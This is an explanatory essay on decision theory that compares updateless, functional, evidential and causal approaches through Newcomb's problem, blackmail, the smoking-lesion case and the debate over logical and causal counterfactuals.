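### Choosing the policy first

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, applies this kind of comparison to every choice. The agent finds the policy that looked best before it made its observations, then takes the action that this policy prescribes for what it has observed. Alice keeps her Low card hidden because she would have wanted to commit to hiding it.

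This doesn't help if the predictor examined the agent before the agent could choose a policy. In another version of the virus problem, the researcher works from a copy of the agent's original program. An agent that evaluates its policies as causal interventions treats the copy's answer as fixed, so it sees no benefit in refusing. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* calculates that such an agent, if sure that the copy would give in, might pay $49 million to avoid a modification that would make it refuse.

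Dai's theory therefore has a second part, which Yudkowsky and Spohn discovered independently. The agent supposes that its program gives a different answer wherever the program runs, so that the copy refuses as well. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, relies on the same supposition. It treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function. We can write the two rules as follows:

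- Updateless: choose the π with the highest expected value, supposing that the agent's program computes π.
- Functional: choose the act a with the highest expected value, supposing that the agent's function returns a for the present input.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the agent can see $1,000 in the first and $1,000,000 in the second. An agent following functional decision theory still leaves the $1,000 behind, because if its decision function returned "take both" for this problem, the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left the second box empty.

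Comparing policies doesn't by itself require logical counterfactuals. As long as Alice isn't certain which of the four policies she follows, she can use ordinary conditional probabilities to work out what Bob would guess given each one. But an agent may know the full text of its program, which determines how it responds to every observation, including those it will never make. With two cards and two responses, three of the four policies contradict that text. If the agent has worked out which three, it has to suppose something it knows to be logically false to evaluate any of them.

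Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* asks which laws of logic would fail if a deterministic program were to return something it doesn't actually return, and how that would affect every other program. The paper concedes that these questions may not be meaningful, but says updateless decision theory still needs an answer, because conditioning on an impossible policy would again give 0/0.

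### Is it too late to refuse?

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's paper using the case of someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting how people react, though not infallible, and the victim will never face anything like this again. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is insane because the victim is already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option.

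Refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer almost always avoids people who would refuse. Suppose that ruin is as bad as losing $1 million. Each time they face blackmail, payers lose $1 and refusers lose the equivalent of $1 million. Refusing therefore has the lower expected cost only if refusers face blackmail less than a millionth as often as payers do. Schwarz's case is then much rarer than it sounds, but its rarity doesn't answer his objection, because the victim could still be one of the unlucky refusers.

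A commenter called artifax replied that if the predictions are perfect, refusers never face blackmail, so they can't do worse in that situation. If the predictions are merely good, refusers seldom face it, so they still do better on average. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents who follow functional decision theory often do better on average, but he would instead judge agents by how well they do once they are in a given decision problem, however they got there. He adds that an engineer who wanted an agent to resist blackmail could give it a sense of pride instead of a new decision theory, because an agent that would rather be ruined than submit has an ordinary reason to refuse.

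Refusers gain because they rarely meet a blackmailer. The card game removes that complication, since Alice's policy has no effect on which card she gets. Never showing a card still halves her expected loss. Yet by Schwarz's test, she should show a Low card once she is holding it, so the disagreement is about whether to evaluate her choice before or after the deal.

Before the deal, the two sides have no reason to disagree. A causal decision theorist who could visibly commit would commit to never showing a card, because her commitment would cause Bob to guess one half. An agent that can make commitments therefore has to compare policies, whichever side is right. Schwarz's objection applies only to an agent that made no commitment but acts as if it had.

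Schwarz's technical objections are harder to answer. Supposing that functional decision theory recommends taking both boxes involves a contradiction, and everything follows from a contradiction. So it could be true that under this supposition the second box would be empty, and also that it would contain a million dollars. Schwarz also asks whether the function, if it returned a different answer to one problem, would still return the same answers to the others. This matters because, as Alice's table shows, the value of hiding a Low card depends on what she does with a High one.

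Schwarz wonders why the agent can't simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". This supposition may be false but isn't impossible, since some possible agents choose A. But an agent that supposes this has to decide what else would then be true of it.

### What I do next, or what kind of agent I am

An evidential agent can treat "what kind of agent I am" as evidence. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, work out how this differs from treating only its next act as evidence. Their agent acts and observes in turn. It has a model μ of its environment, which includes a hidden state that it can't see and that may influence its own behaviour. Given its history h, it can calculate the probability of its next observation e in two ways:

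μ(e | h, a)

μ(e | h, a, π)

The first formula conditions on the next act a. The second also conditions on the agent following the policy π for the rest of its life. In both, the value of a policy is the average, over possible observations, of the immediate utility plus the value of continuing with the policy.

For example, suppose half of all people carry a parasite that makes them fond of cats. When they meet a kitten, 80% of carriers and 20% of other people pet it. An agent is deciding whether to see a doctor who can remove the parasite, and it plans not to pet any kitten it meets. If it conditions only on its next act, and seeing a doctor is no evidence either way, its probability of having the parasite stays at 0.5. If it is sure to meet a kitten and conditions on its whole policy, the probability is

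(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

If the agent has only an even chance of meeting a kitten, the probability is 0.4. The evidence is weaker because a life without kittens is consistent with any policy about kittens.

Everitt and colleagues programmed a version of this problem in which petting the kitten adds 1 to the agent's utility, untreated illness subtracts 10 and seeing the doctor subtracts 4. They compared these two kinds of evidential agent with a causal agent, and also tried two variants of Newcomb's problem. In one, the agent can look into the opaque box before choosing. In the other, before the prediction is made, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes.

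| Problem | Conditions on its next act | Conditions on its whole policy | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasite | Sees the doctor, doesn't pet | Doesn't see the doctor, doesn't pet | Sees the doctor, pets |
| Newcomb with a look | Doesn't look, takes one box | Doesn't look, takes one box | Doesn't care about looking, takes both |
| Newcomb with a contract | Doesn't sign, takes one box | Doesn't sign, takes one box | Signs, takes one box |

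The agent that conditions on its whole policy makes the worst choices about the parasite. It skips the doctor because it wouldn't pet a kitten that it may never meet. For the causal agent, they prove that the distinction disappears:

μ(e | h, do(π)) = μ(e | h, do(a))

where a is the act that π assigns to h. Setting future acts by intervention provides no evidence about the hidden state, and in their model future acts can't cause present observations.

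Conditioning on the whole policy doesn't make an agent updateless. The history h remains part of the condition, so Alice would still show her Low card after seeing it. Planning ahead wouldn't change this, because Everitt and colleagues require a policy to look best at every later step too. They explain that an agent likewise can't make rain less likely by planning to do something improbable if it rains, because once it rained, the agent would want to do something else.

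The two evidential agents refuse to look into the opaque box because they know they would take both boxes once they saw what was inside. An updateless agent has no reason to avoid looking, since its policy can be to take one box whatever it sees. Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither evidential nor causal decision theory is satisfactory. They also note that their causal graphs omit the purely logical connection between an agent and an opponent that runs the same program.

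### Would a different act mean a different program?

Jessica Taylor at first denied that there is any fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. She later proposed a way to keep such facts without supposing anything impossible. She imagines a robot that reads its own source code, A, and then performs act X. Later it runs A, sees that A returns X, and wonders what would have happened if it had performed Y, a question that looks like a logical counterfactual.

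Taylor replies that the robot is wrong to hold its source code fixed, because that code depends on its whole policy. A robot that runs program A can't have a policy of doing Y when it reads A. If the robot had followed such a policy, it would have had some other program, B, and would have read B instead. Supposing this means supposing a different robot, but it involves no contradiction, much like Schwarz's "I am the kind of agent who chooses A".

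The proposal also deals with spurious counterfactuals. The agent with the two bills may prove that program A takes the five, but it no longer infers arbitrary consequences from taking the ten. It concludes only that if it took the ten, it would be running a different program, so it can still ask what the clerk would pay. Taylor thinks the agent would then not need to play chicken.

In return, the agent can no longer assume that what it sees now is independent of what it will do later. If it had a different program, something must also have led its programmers to write that program. Like Fernandes's evidential counterfactuals, Taylor's let the past vary with the supposition. She admits that the supposition doesn't determine which program B is. One suggestion in reply was to choose the program that is exactly like A except for its answer in this one situation. But a troll like the one at the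 bridge could punish an agent for having such an exception.

Demski objects that a world containing the other program may differ from ours in ways unrelated to the choice. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a left path with a reward of 10 and a right path with a reward of 5. After a lifetime of learning that left is better, it asks what would happen if it went right. By Taylor's account, it would then be an agent that goes right despite everything it has learned. Such agents may live in unusual worlds, and in some of them the reward for going right may be 100.

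Demski then imagines selves with built-in exceptions. The Nth self normally goes left, but it is programmed to go right whenever it has taken at least N turns and gone right on no more than 1/N of them. If one in ten of these selves lives in a world far better than ours, there is likely to be a very lucky one somewhere around N = 10. Whenever the real agent has gone right on less than about a tenth of its turns, the lucky self would go right. Going left would prove that the real agent isn't the lucky self, so it goes right. It keeps doing this forever and earns an average of about 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5 per turn instead of 10. He admits that he is guessing how such an agent would reason.

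Taylor replied that holding the program fixed is even stranger, because we then have to suppose that a program that maximises money goes right even though left plainly pays more. It is easier to imagine that an agent that goes right isn't maximising money. If an agent intends to go right on its hundredth turn, it should expect to discover that its program isn't a pure maximiser. She agreed that worlds with other programs might be strange in ways that cause trouble, and expected her proposal to have much in common with evidential decision theory. Demski then found the idea more plausible, but still thought his objection would defeat it.

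The agent in Demski's objection treats its own action as evidence of what kind of agent it is, like the agent that always goes left because it believes only a damaged agent would go right. Taylor's proposal removes the contradiction but not this mistake. She has since said that the proposal works less well than she first thought.

### Forgetting what one knows about oneself

An agent can also avoid impossible suppositions by giving up the knowledge that makes them impossible. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris Leong (2019) considers two transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, who puts a million dollars in one box only if the agent would take just that box on seeing the money. An agent that sees the million can infer that it will take only that box, so no other act is consistent with what it knows.

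Leong proposes that the agent set aside its knowledge of what it will do. It must then also set aside the fact that the box is full, because it could infer its choice from that. This leaves two consistent possibilities, in which the agent either sees a full box and takes only that box, for $1,000,000, or sees an empty box and takes both, for $1,000. The first is better, so the agent should take one box.

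For the two bills, the agent forgets that it is trying to get as much money as possible. It remembers only that it follows some strategy that takes the five with probability p and the ten otherwise. Its expected payment is

5p + 10(1 − p)

This is highest at p = 0, so the agent takes the ten. It doesn't need to explore or to suppose that a money-maximising program takes the smaller bill.

Forgetting can force an agent to consider whole policies. In another of Leong's examples, an agent that takes one transparent box later gets to choose between $1,000 and $2,000, while an agent that takes both boxes gets to choose between nothing and $10 million. If the agent has forgotten how it makes decisions, it can't predict its later choice, so it can't put a single value on taking one box. Leong solves this by combining the three decisions into one policy. The best policy that takes one box yields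 $1,002,000, and the best policy that takes both yields $10,001,000, so the agent should take both.

To decide whether to fill the box, the perfect predictor has to work out what the agent would do if it saw a full box. But an agent that would take both boxes can never see a full one. Leong answers that the predictor can run the agent's program on an input that represents a full box. The program can respond to that input even if the situation could never arise.

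Choosing what to forget is the hard part, and Leong's method for it is still informal. If the agent forgets too little, only one act is possible. If it forgets its whole program, it may be unable to recognise that program inside a predictor. In Leong's examples, the problem description already says that the predictor is accurate, so the agent can forget the rest. An agent that had to discover this by comparing its own program with the predictor's couldn't forget its program until it had finished. Leong describes the alternative agent as running a function that is similar to the original but has a different output, and doesn't yet specify which similarities count. The same question applies to Taylor's program B.

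### Too many policies to list

Alice can write down all her policies because she has only two cards and two responses. With n possible observations and k acts, there are kⁿ policies. An agent that learns the answers to ten yes-or-no questions before choosing between two bills has 1,024 possible observations and 2^1,024 policies, a number with more than 300 digits. If nobody responds to what the agent would do in other situations, it can wait for its observation and compare two acts. If someone does respond, the agent can't examine every policy, but it can compare simple rules. "Never show a card" is a short rule that covers every card in the deck, though the best short rule may be worse than the best policy.

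Demski and Garrabrant raise the more serious problem that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every situation. An agent smaller than its world can't do this, because it keeps having to think of new possibilities. Suppose Alice draws a joker but hadn't known the deck had any, so her policy doesn't cover jokers. She can ask what she would have committed to if she had known about them, but this is a counterfactual about an earlier self with different beliefs. The answer depends on how likely she would have thought a joker was, and on what she would have expected Bob to infer from a hidden card.

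The agent's calculations since then cause a similar difficulty. If the agent ignored them along with its observations, it would lose what it had worked out about programs, including which ones depend on its own. Demski told Taylor that there is no reason to expect such an agent to have good beliefs about what a given program does, because finding out takes reasoning. Taylor wants her agent to ignore its observations but keep its calculations. This works for Alice, who ignores her card but still needs her calculation of the difference between 25 and 50 cents.

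Demski was uneasy about treating the two kinds of uncertainty so differently. A version of counterfactual mugging that uses the 87,653rd digit of π instead of a coin shows why. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for money, and if it is odd, the predictor rewards an agent that would have paid. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit should want to be one that pays, just as with the coin. But if it calculates that the digit is even and takes this as given, it will see no advantage in paying. To see one, it would have to consider what would have happened if the digit had been odd, which is another logical counterfactual.

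## Can ordinary conditional beliefs replace counterfactuals?

There is no settled account of what it means to suppose that a digit of π is different, or that a program returns something it doesn't, so it would be convenient if an agent could choose without such suppositions. An agent that hasn't made up its mind already has conditional beliefs such as "if I take the five, I'll get five dollars", and evidential decision theory relies only on these. Its critics reply that the agent needs to know what it *would* get if it took the five, and that this is sometimes a different question.

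### One predictor, two calculations

In evidential decision theory, the value of an act A is

V(A) = Σ_O P(O|A) × v(O)

where O ranges over the possible outcomes and v(O) is how good each one is. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that someone facing a major decision should ask what would happen if they performed each act. Their formula puts the probability of a counterfactual in place of the conditional probability:

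U(A) = Σ_O P(A □→ O) × v(O)

Here "A □→ O" is short for "if A were the case, O would be the case".

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, works out both values for Newcomb's problem. The agent is 99% confident that the predictor is right, whichever choice it makes, and values each dollar equally. The evidential values are:

- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

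The 99% plays no direct part in the counterfactual calculation, because the agent's choice doesn't change what is in the opaque box. Let m be the agent's probability that the million is there:

- One box: m × 1,000,000
- Both boxes: m × 1,001,000 + (1 − m) × 1,000 = m × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 for every value of m.

Kment also describes an argument for taking both boxes that goes back to Nozick. If the agent could see into the opaque box, it would take both boxes, whether it saw a million dollars or nothing. It knows this without looking, so it seems odd not to do what its better-informed self would do. A defender of taking one box can reply that better information isn't always worth having in this problem, which is why Everitt and colleagues' evidential agents refuse to look.

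The counterfactual formula has its own problem, because it assumes there is always a fact about which outcome an act would bring. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of paying $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. Suppose nothing settles how the coin would land if you took the bet. Then "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" are both false, and both have probability zero. The formula therefore gives the bet a value of zero, the same as not betting. Lewis's version of causal decision theory avoids this because its hypotheses can specify the *chance* of each outcome, which can be definite even if nothing settles the outcome.

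### Smoking and cravings

The standard case against relying on conditional beliefs involves no predictor. Suppose, contrary to fact, that smoking is harmless and that smokers get cancer more often only because a gene causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. An agent that enjoys smoking but fears cancer will learn from the statistics that cancer is more likely given that it smokes. If it gives up smoking for that reason, it loses the pleasure without reducing its risk of cancer.

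*Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend, 2022) explains that evidential decision theorists answer this by looking for something the agent can observe about itself that accounts for the correlation. In the "tickle defence", which Ellery Eells proposed in 1982, the agent observes its craving for a cigarette.

To see how the defence works, we can add some invented numbers. Half of all people carry the gene, and 40% of carriers get cancer, compared with 10% of other people. The craving affects 90% of carriers and 10% of the rest. Of the people who feel it, 80% smoke, while only 20% of those who don't feel it smoke. The gene has no other influence on smoking. The probability of cancer is then:

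| What the agent knows about itself | If it smokes | If it doesn't smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 18% |
| It feels the craving | 37% | 37% |
| It doesn't feel the craving | 13% | 13% |

An agent that feels the craving already has evidence that it is more likely to get cancer, and its choice to smoke or not adds no further evidence. Statisticians say that the craving "screens off" smoking from cancer. An evidential agent that notices its craving will therefore smoke, as a causal agent would.

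This works only if the agent can observe whatever links the gene to its choice. If the gene also affected how the agent weighs reasons, and the agent couldn't detect this, smoking would still be evidence of cancer. The same condition applies in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor relied only on inclinations that the agent can observe in itself, the agent's choice would give it no further evidence about the opaque box, and an evidential agent would take both boxes. But the choice would still be correlated with the box's contents if the predictor read the agent's program and the agent couldn't fully analyse that program itself.

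Vassend thinks that evidential theorists who argue in this way are in effect controlling for common causes, as a causal theorist would. He warns that if both sides may justify their probabilities in any way they like, the theories no longer differ. He also argues that a gap remains in ordinary cases, where the best act may not influence the outcome the agent wants. He says that such an act can never be the best one on evidential decision theory. His main complaint is that, whether or not the theory picks the wrong act, it can't reproduce the reasoning that leads to a good choice.

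### "If I do" and "if I did"

Philosophers usually call "if I take the five, I'll get five dollars" an indicative conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* uses a pair of sentences to show how indicatives differ from counterfactuals. Most people accept the indicative "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", since somebody killed him, but they can still reject the counterfactual "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have".

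The difference is harder to find when the act is in the future. In another example from the encyclopedia, someone warns you, "If you go in, you will get hurt." You stay outside, and the roof collapses. The speaker can then say, "If you had gone in, you would have got hurt. I told you so," as though the two sentences meant the same thing.

Keith DeRose argued in "The Conditionals of Deliberation" (2010) that agents deliberate with indicative conditionals. On his account, an agent can assert "if A, then C" if adding A to its beliefs as a certainty would put it in a position to assert C (quoted in the discussion note *DeRose on the Conditionals of Deliberation*). It can apply this test to each of its options without asking what would have happened in a world unlike its own.

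DeRose saw that some indicative conditionals are bad guides to action. In his example, Sophie is choosing between a seminary and the army. Choosing the seminary would be strong evidence that she has a genetic condition that will almost certainly kill her before she is 40. So she has good grounds to accept "if I go to seminary, I will die before the age of 40". But this gives her no reason to join the army, since her choice has no effect on her genes. DeRose concludes that a conditional is useful in deliberation only if it doesn't rest on "backtracking" grounds. Sophie's grounds backtrack because she reasons from her choice to its likely cause, and from that cause to her death.

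DeRose applies the same test to Sly Pete, a poker player on a riverboat who has secretly learned his opponent's cards. One observer, who knows this but hasn't seen either hand, can accept "if Pete calls, he will win". Another, who has seen that Pete's hand is worse, can accept "if Pete calls, he will lose". Only the second conditional is useful to Pete, and DeRose thinks this is because the first relies on backtracking from Pete's call to the cards that would explain it.

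In DeRose's view, "if Pete were to call, he would win" means roughly the same as the version with "calls", but speakers use "were" to signal that their grounds don't backtrack. Replying to a critic, DeRose (2012) later wrote that the two versions also differ in literal content in ways that matter for deliberation.

The discussion note disputes the ban on backtracking, using a case by the philosopher Andy Egan. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, but he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button, and he doesn't want to die. Egan thinks Paul shouldn't press it. But the reason against pressing it, that Paul would then probably be a psychopath, backtracks as much as Sophie's does. The note adds that the first observer on the riverboat needn't backtrack, since he can rely on Pete's habit of calling only with the better hand.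 But Pete would be abandoning this habit if he called because he had heard that he would win. The note proposes that a conditional is useless in deliberation if we can accept it only as long as the deliberation doesn't depend on it.

Neither test would have protected the agent that proved it should take the five. Its belief "if I take the ten, I'll get nothing" involved no inference to an earlier cause. The belief was true because the agent relied on it, whereas Pete's conditional would stop being acceptable if he relied on it. The agent's mistake looks more like one that DeRose discusses separately. Someone who believes that the butler did it can infer that either the butler or the gardener did it, but shouldn't then infer that if the butler didn't do it, the gardener did. Similarly, an agent that is sure it will take the five shouldn't infer that if it doesn't take the five, it will get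 nothing.

So an agent can probably deliberate with indicatives instead of counterfactual *sentences* if it can tell which indicatives to rely on. But it still needs causal knowledge to apply DeRose's test, because it has to know which facts come before its choice in the causal order.

### Is it causes that matter, or counterfactuals?

Brian Hedden (2023) argued the opposite, that an agent needs counterfactuals rather than causes. Gallow, who disagrees with him, describes one of Hedden's cases. You want a window broken, and someone else's rock is about to break it. If you throw your own rock, it will knock the other one aside and break the window instead. Your throw would cause what you want, but throwing is pointless because the window would have broken anyway.

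In another case, you can go for a walk before dinner or stay at home. You care only about walking and whether dessert, which is already made, is cake or jelly. Going for a walk doesn't *cause* you to go for a walk, so Hedden suspects that a theory based only on effects will leave out the main reason for going.

Gallow answers by distinguishing between causing an outcome and influencing whether it happens. Your throw would cause the window to break, and you would be to blame, but *whether* you throw doesn't influence whether the window breaks. He argues that causal decision theorists have nearly always meant influence. Their formulas also count the value of the act itself. If a walk and cake are each worth 2, jelly is worth 0, and cake is as likely as jelly, then going for a walk is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, and staying at home is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.

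If Gallow is right, Hedden's proposal and the usual versions of causal decision theory use the same kind of counterfactual, one that holds fixed everything the act doesn't influence. Ordinary speech doesn't always follow this rule. *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* describes two people on a high roof with no safety net. One tells the other that he would die if he jumped. The other replies that he has no death wish, so if he jumped, there would be a net. Both remarks can be true, because the first holds fixed the absence of a net and the second holds fixed the wish to live. Someone deciding whether to jump needs the first counterfactual, because jumping wouldn't make a net appear.

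### Either the past or the laws

It isn't always possible to hold fixed everything that an act doesn't influence. Suppose the laws of nature are deterministic and the agent takes the ten. The initial state of the universe, together with the laws, implies that it does. If the agent had taken the five, either the initial state would have been different or something would have broken a law. Yet taking a five-dollar bill doesn't seem to influence the initial state or the laws.

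Lewis accepted a small breach of the laws. On his account, if the agent had taken the five, history would have been the same until shortly before the choice. Then a "small miracle" would have occurred, such as one extra neuron firing, and events would have followed the actual laws again. Other philosophers, including Cian Dorr, keep the laws and say that the universe would have started in a slightly different state, perhaps one that nobody could have told apart from the actual one until the moment of choice.

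For most decisions, it makes no difference which of them is right. The clerk pays for the bill that the agent takes and has no interest in the early universe. But the philosopher Arif Ahmed devised bets in which it does matter. In Gallow's version of one of them, you are certain that the laws are deterministic and that nothing ever breaks them, and you have to choose between two bets:

| | Nothing ever breaks a law | Something breaks a law |
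|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

Bet A is plainly better, since you are certain to get $10 from it and only $1 from bet B. But if we calculate with Lewis's counterfactuals, B comes out $1 ahead whichever bet you take. If you take A, you get $10, but taking B would have required a miracle, and B would then have paid $11. If you take B, you get $1, but taking A would have required a miracle, and A would then have paid nothing.

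Dorr's account gives the right answer for this bet but the wrong one if we change the columns. Suppose the first column is "the universe began in state C", which you are certain is true, and the second is "it began in some other state". On Dorr's account, choosing differently would have required the universe to begin in a different state, so B again comes out $1 better.

The choice doesn't have to be about miracles to cause trouble for Lewis. In another of Ahmed's cases, which Kment sets out, you can raise your arm or keep it down. Let P be the claim that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws, implies that you keep it down. The payoffs are:

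| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

You are certain that determinism holds. So if you raise your arm, P is false and you lose $1, and if you keep it down, P is true and you win $1. But P concerns yesterday and the actual laws, so on Lewis's account its truth doesn't depend on what you do now. If p is your probability that P is true, raising your arm is worth 11p − 1 and keeping it down is worth 11p − 10. The counterfactual formula therefore favours raising your arm by $9. Kment compares raising your arm to betting that you are not taking that very bet.

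Hedden uses a similar bet, but the claim is about whatever laws would hold, not the actual ones. He thinks Lewis's counterfactuals then favour the right act. He argues that after a small miracle, the laws would still be deterministic but would contain an exception for the place where the miracle happened, so they would still imply what the agent does. Gallow replies that Lewis counts only regularities as laws, and a description of what happened in one place isn't a regularity.

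Evidential decision theory gives the right answer to all of these bets, because the agent's beliefs about what it will win given each act already include the connection between the act, the past and the laws. Causal decision theorists have several defences. According to Gallow, Joyce denies that the bets are genuine decisions, while Dorr thinks they are too outlandish for our judgements about them to be worth much. Dorr's defence has some force, since settling such a bet may require a being that knows the whole history of the universe. Joyce's is less convincing for a bounded agent, which can be certain of determinism and still be unable to predict its own choice.

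Kment proposes a compromise. The agent should use the evidential formula on the assumption that facts beyond its influence determine its act, and the counterfactual formula on the assumption that they don't. The act's overall value is the average of the two results, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each assumption is. In Ahmed's cases, the agent is certain of determinism, so only the evidential result counts. The drawback is that Kment has to reject the principle behind taking both boxes in some versions of Newcomb's problem, namely that an agent should prefer an act that does better whatever the facts beyond its influence may be.

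### Can we keep both fixed?

Gallow wants to keep causal decision theory and accept the natural judgements that, if you had chosen differently, no law of nature would have been broken and the universe would have begun in the same state. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, a critical post by Schwarz, explains that Gallow does this by counting a counterfactual as true if some correct causal model yields its "then" part once we intervene on the model to make its "if" part true.

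For example, let B be 1 if you bet on heads and 0 if you don't, and let H be 1 if the coin lands heads. You win (W = 1) only if you bet and the coin lands heads:

W = B × H

You didn't bet, and the coin landed heads, so B is 0 and H is 1. If we change B to 1 and leave H alone, W becomes 1. So if you had bet, you would have won. This agrees with Dorst's view of the coin and not with Fernandes's.

A model can include your choice and either whether anything breaks a law or the initial state of the universe. Changing your choice leaves the laws unbroken in the first model and the initial state unchanged in the second. But no correct model contains all three variables, because Gallow requires that every combination of values be possible, and unbroken deterministic laws together with the actual initial state allow only one choice.

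Gallow gives up the rule that lets us join two consequences of the same supposition. So it is true that the laws would have held, and true that the initial state would have been the same, but we can't conclude that both would have been so. Without that rule, causal decision theory recommends bet A whether the columns are about laws or about the initial state.

Schwarz asks how two correct models of the same world can fail to combine into a larger one, and shows how this problem affects bets. Suppose one deal pays $1 if the laws are unbroken and costs $1 if they aren't, and another does the same for the initial state. On Gallow's account, you should accept each of them. A single deal combining the two would pay $2 if both conditions hold, cost $2 if neither does, and otherwise pay nothing. As Schwarz reads Gallow, it is unclear whether to accept the combined deal because no correct model represents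 it, even though it pays exactly what the two separate deals pay together.

He also objects that the account may let present choices change the past. Suppose the laws contain a number that could be 0 or 1 and is actually 1. Given the actual initial state, if the number is 1, a certain historical event happens and you decline to bet against it. If the number were 0, the event would never have happened and you would bet against it. A variable could record only that some unbroken law of this form holds, whichever number it contains. This variable, the initial state and your choice can occur in every combination, so Gallow's conditions seem to allow them in one model. In that model, if you had bet that the event never happened, you would have won.

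One of Schwarz's objections was about a coin that someone tosses with a different hand depending on whether you bet. The equation W = B × H seems to imply that you would have won if you had bet, even though there would have been a different toss. Gallow replied in the comments that a larger model would show your bet influencing the toss, so the small model was never correct. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder for a limited agent to use, since the agent would have to know that no larger model contains an influence it has overlooked.

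### Conditionals that expire

Jessica Taylor earlier denied that there is any fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. This view, which she calls counterfactual nonrealism, avoids the choice between miracles and a different past. It holds that there is only the sequence of the agent's actions and observations. While the agent is undecided, it works out what must follow if it takes each act, and picks the act with the best guaranteed result.

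These conditionals are useful only until the agent decides. Afterwards, it may work out that its program could only return "ten". Every material conditional about taking the five is then vacuously true, and therefore useless. Relying on these conditionals suits bounded agents, whose alternatives exist because they have not finished a calculation. But as Taylor recognised, it also leaves them open to the spurious proofs that lead an agent to take the five.

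She gave up the view mainly because it makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choice. Suppose an observer with a faster computer has run the agent's program and knows that it will take the five. For the observer, "if the agent takes the ten, it gets ten dollars" and "if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing" are both true, so the observer has no grounds for calling the five a mistake. A slower observer, who doesn't know what the agent will do, can see that the ten is better. The agent will be in the faster observer's position once it has thought long enough, so it can't even criticise its own past choices.

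The objection is weaker if the agents use conditional probabilities and are willing to set some knowledge aside. The faster observer can ignore what it knows about the agent's act, as Leong's agents do and as Fernandes does when she goes back to a branchpoint. It can then expect ten dollars given that the agent takes the ten. If a second observer knows that the ten is forged, the two will have an ordinary factual disagreement until they share this information.

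Conditional probabilities don't determine which knowledge the observers should set aside. Suppose two of them have looked into the opaque box in Newcomb's problem and found the million, and the agent then takes only that box. If one observer keeps this knowledge, she will say that the agent threw away $1,000. If the other sets it aside because the agent's choice was evidence about the box's contents, he will say that the agent chose well. They disagree even though they know the same facts. A theory of counterfactuals would settle this by specifying what to hold fixed, so Taylor's objection does identify something that conditional beliefs lack.

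Demski thinks that conditional probabilities are a better basis for nonrealism than material conditionals, particularly when an agent considers a whole policy. Suppose the lamp beside the two bills is equally likely to be red or green, and the agent thinks it equally likely to take either bill under each light. To evaluate a policy of taking the five under red, it might condition on "if the light is red, I take the five". As a material conditional, this is true whenever the light is green. The probability of green, given the conditional, is

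0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3

An agent that wanted the light to be green would count this in favour of the policy, even though the policy does not affect the light's colour.

It would be more natural to treat the agent as a function A and condition on A(red) = five, but Demski objects that a nonrealist isn't entitled to do this. By his test, someone believes in real counterfactuals if they think a conditional claim can still be either true or false once we know that its condition isn't met. Suppose we know that the coin in counterfactual mugging landed heads. The material conditional "if tails, the agent pays" is then automatically true, and the probability that the agent pays given tails is undefined. But A(tails) = pay can still be either true or false. Anyone who uses the function therefore accepts that there is a fact about what the agent would do in a situation that hasn't arisen.

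Taylor answered that when the input comes from the senses, A(tails) = pay is a fact about a computation. We can run the program on "tails" whatever the coin did, without supposing that logic is different. She wanted to avoid only suppositions that contradict logic, and Demski accepted this. Her reply makes the view more defensible but narrower. On this view, there are facts about what a program returns for inputs it never receives, but no fact about what would follow if it returned something it doesn't return. The original difficulty comes back if logic determines the input, as when the predictor uses a digit of π instead of a coin.

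### When do they recommend the same act?

We can compare the two approaches by writing both formulas in terms of hypotheses K about everything relevant that the act doesn't influence, such as whether the opaque box is full. If v(A, K) is the value to expect from doing A when K is true, the formulas become:

- Evidential: V(A) = Σ_K P(K|A) × v(A, K)
- Causal: U(A) = Σ_K P(K) × v(A, K)

Conditional beliefs and counterfactuals give the same values if P(K|A) = P(K) for every act A and every hypothesis K, meaning the agent learns nothing about the background facts from its choice. This holds for the two bills with an ordinary clerk, for a smoker who has noticed the craving, and for someone who knows they are careful about their health and is deciding whether to take the supplement. In these cases, an agent can choose by conditional probability as long as each act has a nonzero probability.

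Evidential and causal decision theory can recommend the same act even if they assign different values to it. In Newcomb's problem, $1,000 is one thousandth of $1,000,000, so an evidential agent takes one box only if doing so raises the probability of the million by more than one in a thousand. A predictor that is right 50.05% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, is exactly at this limit. With a worse predictor, both theories recommend taking both boxes.

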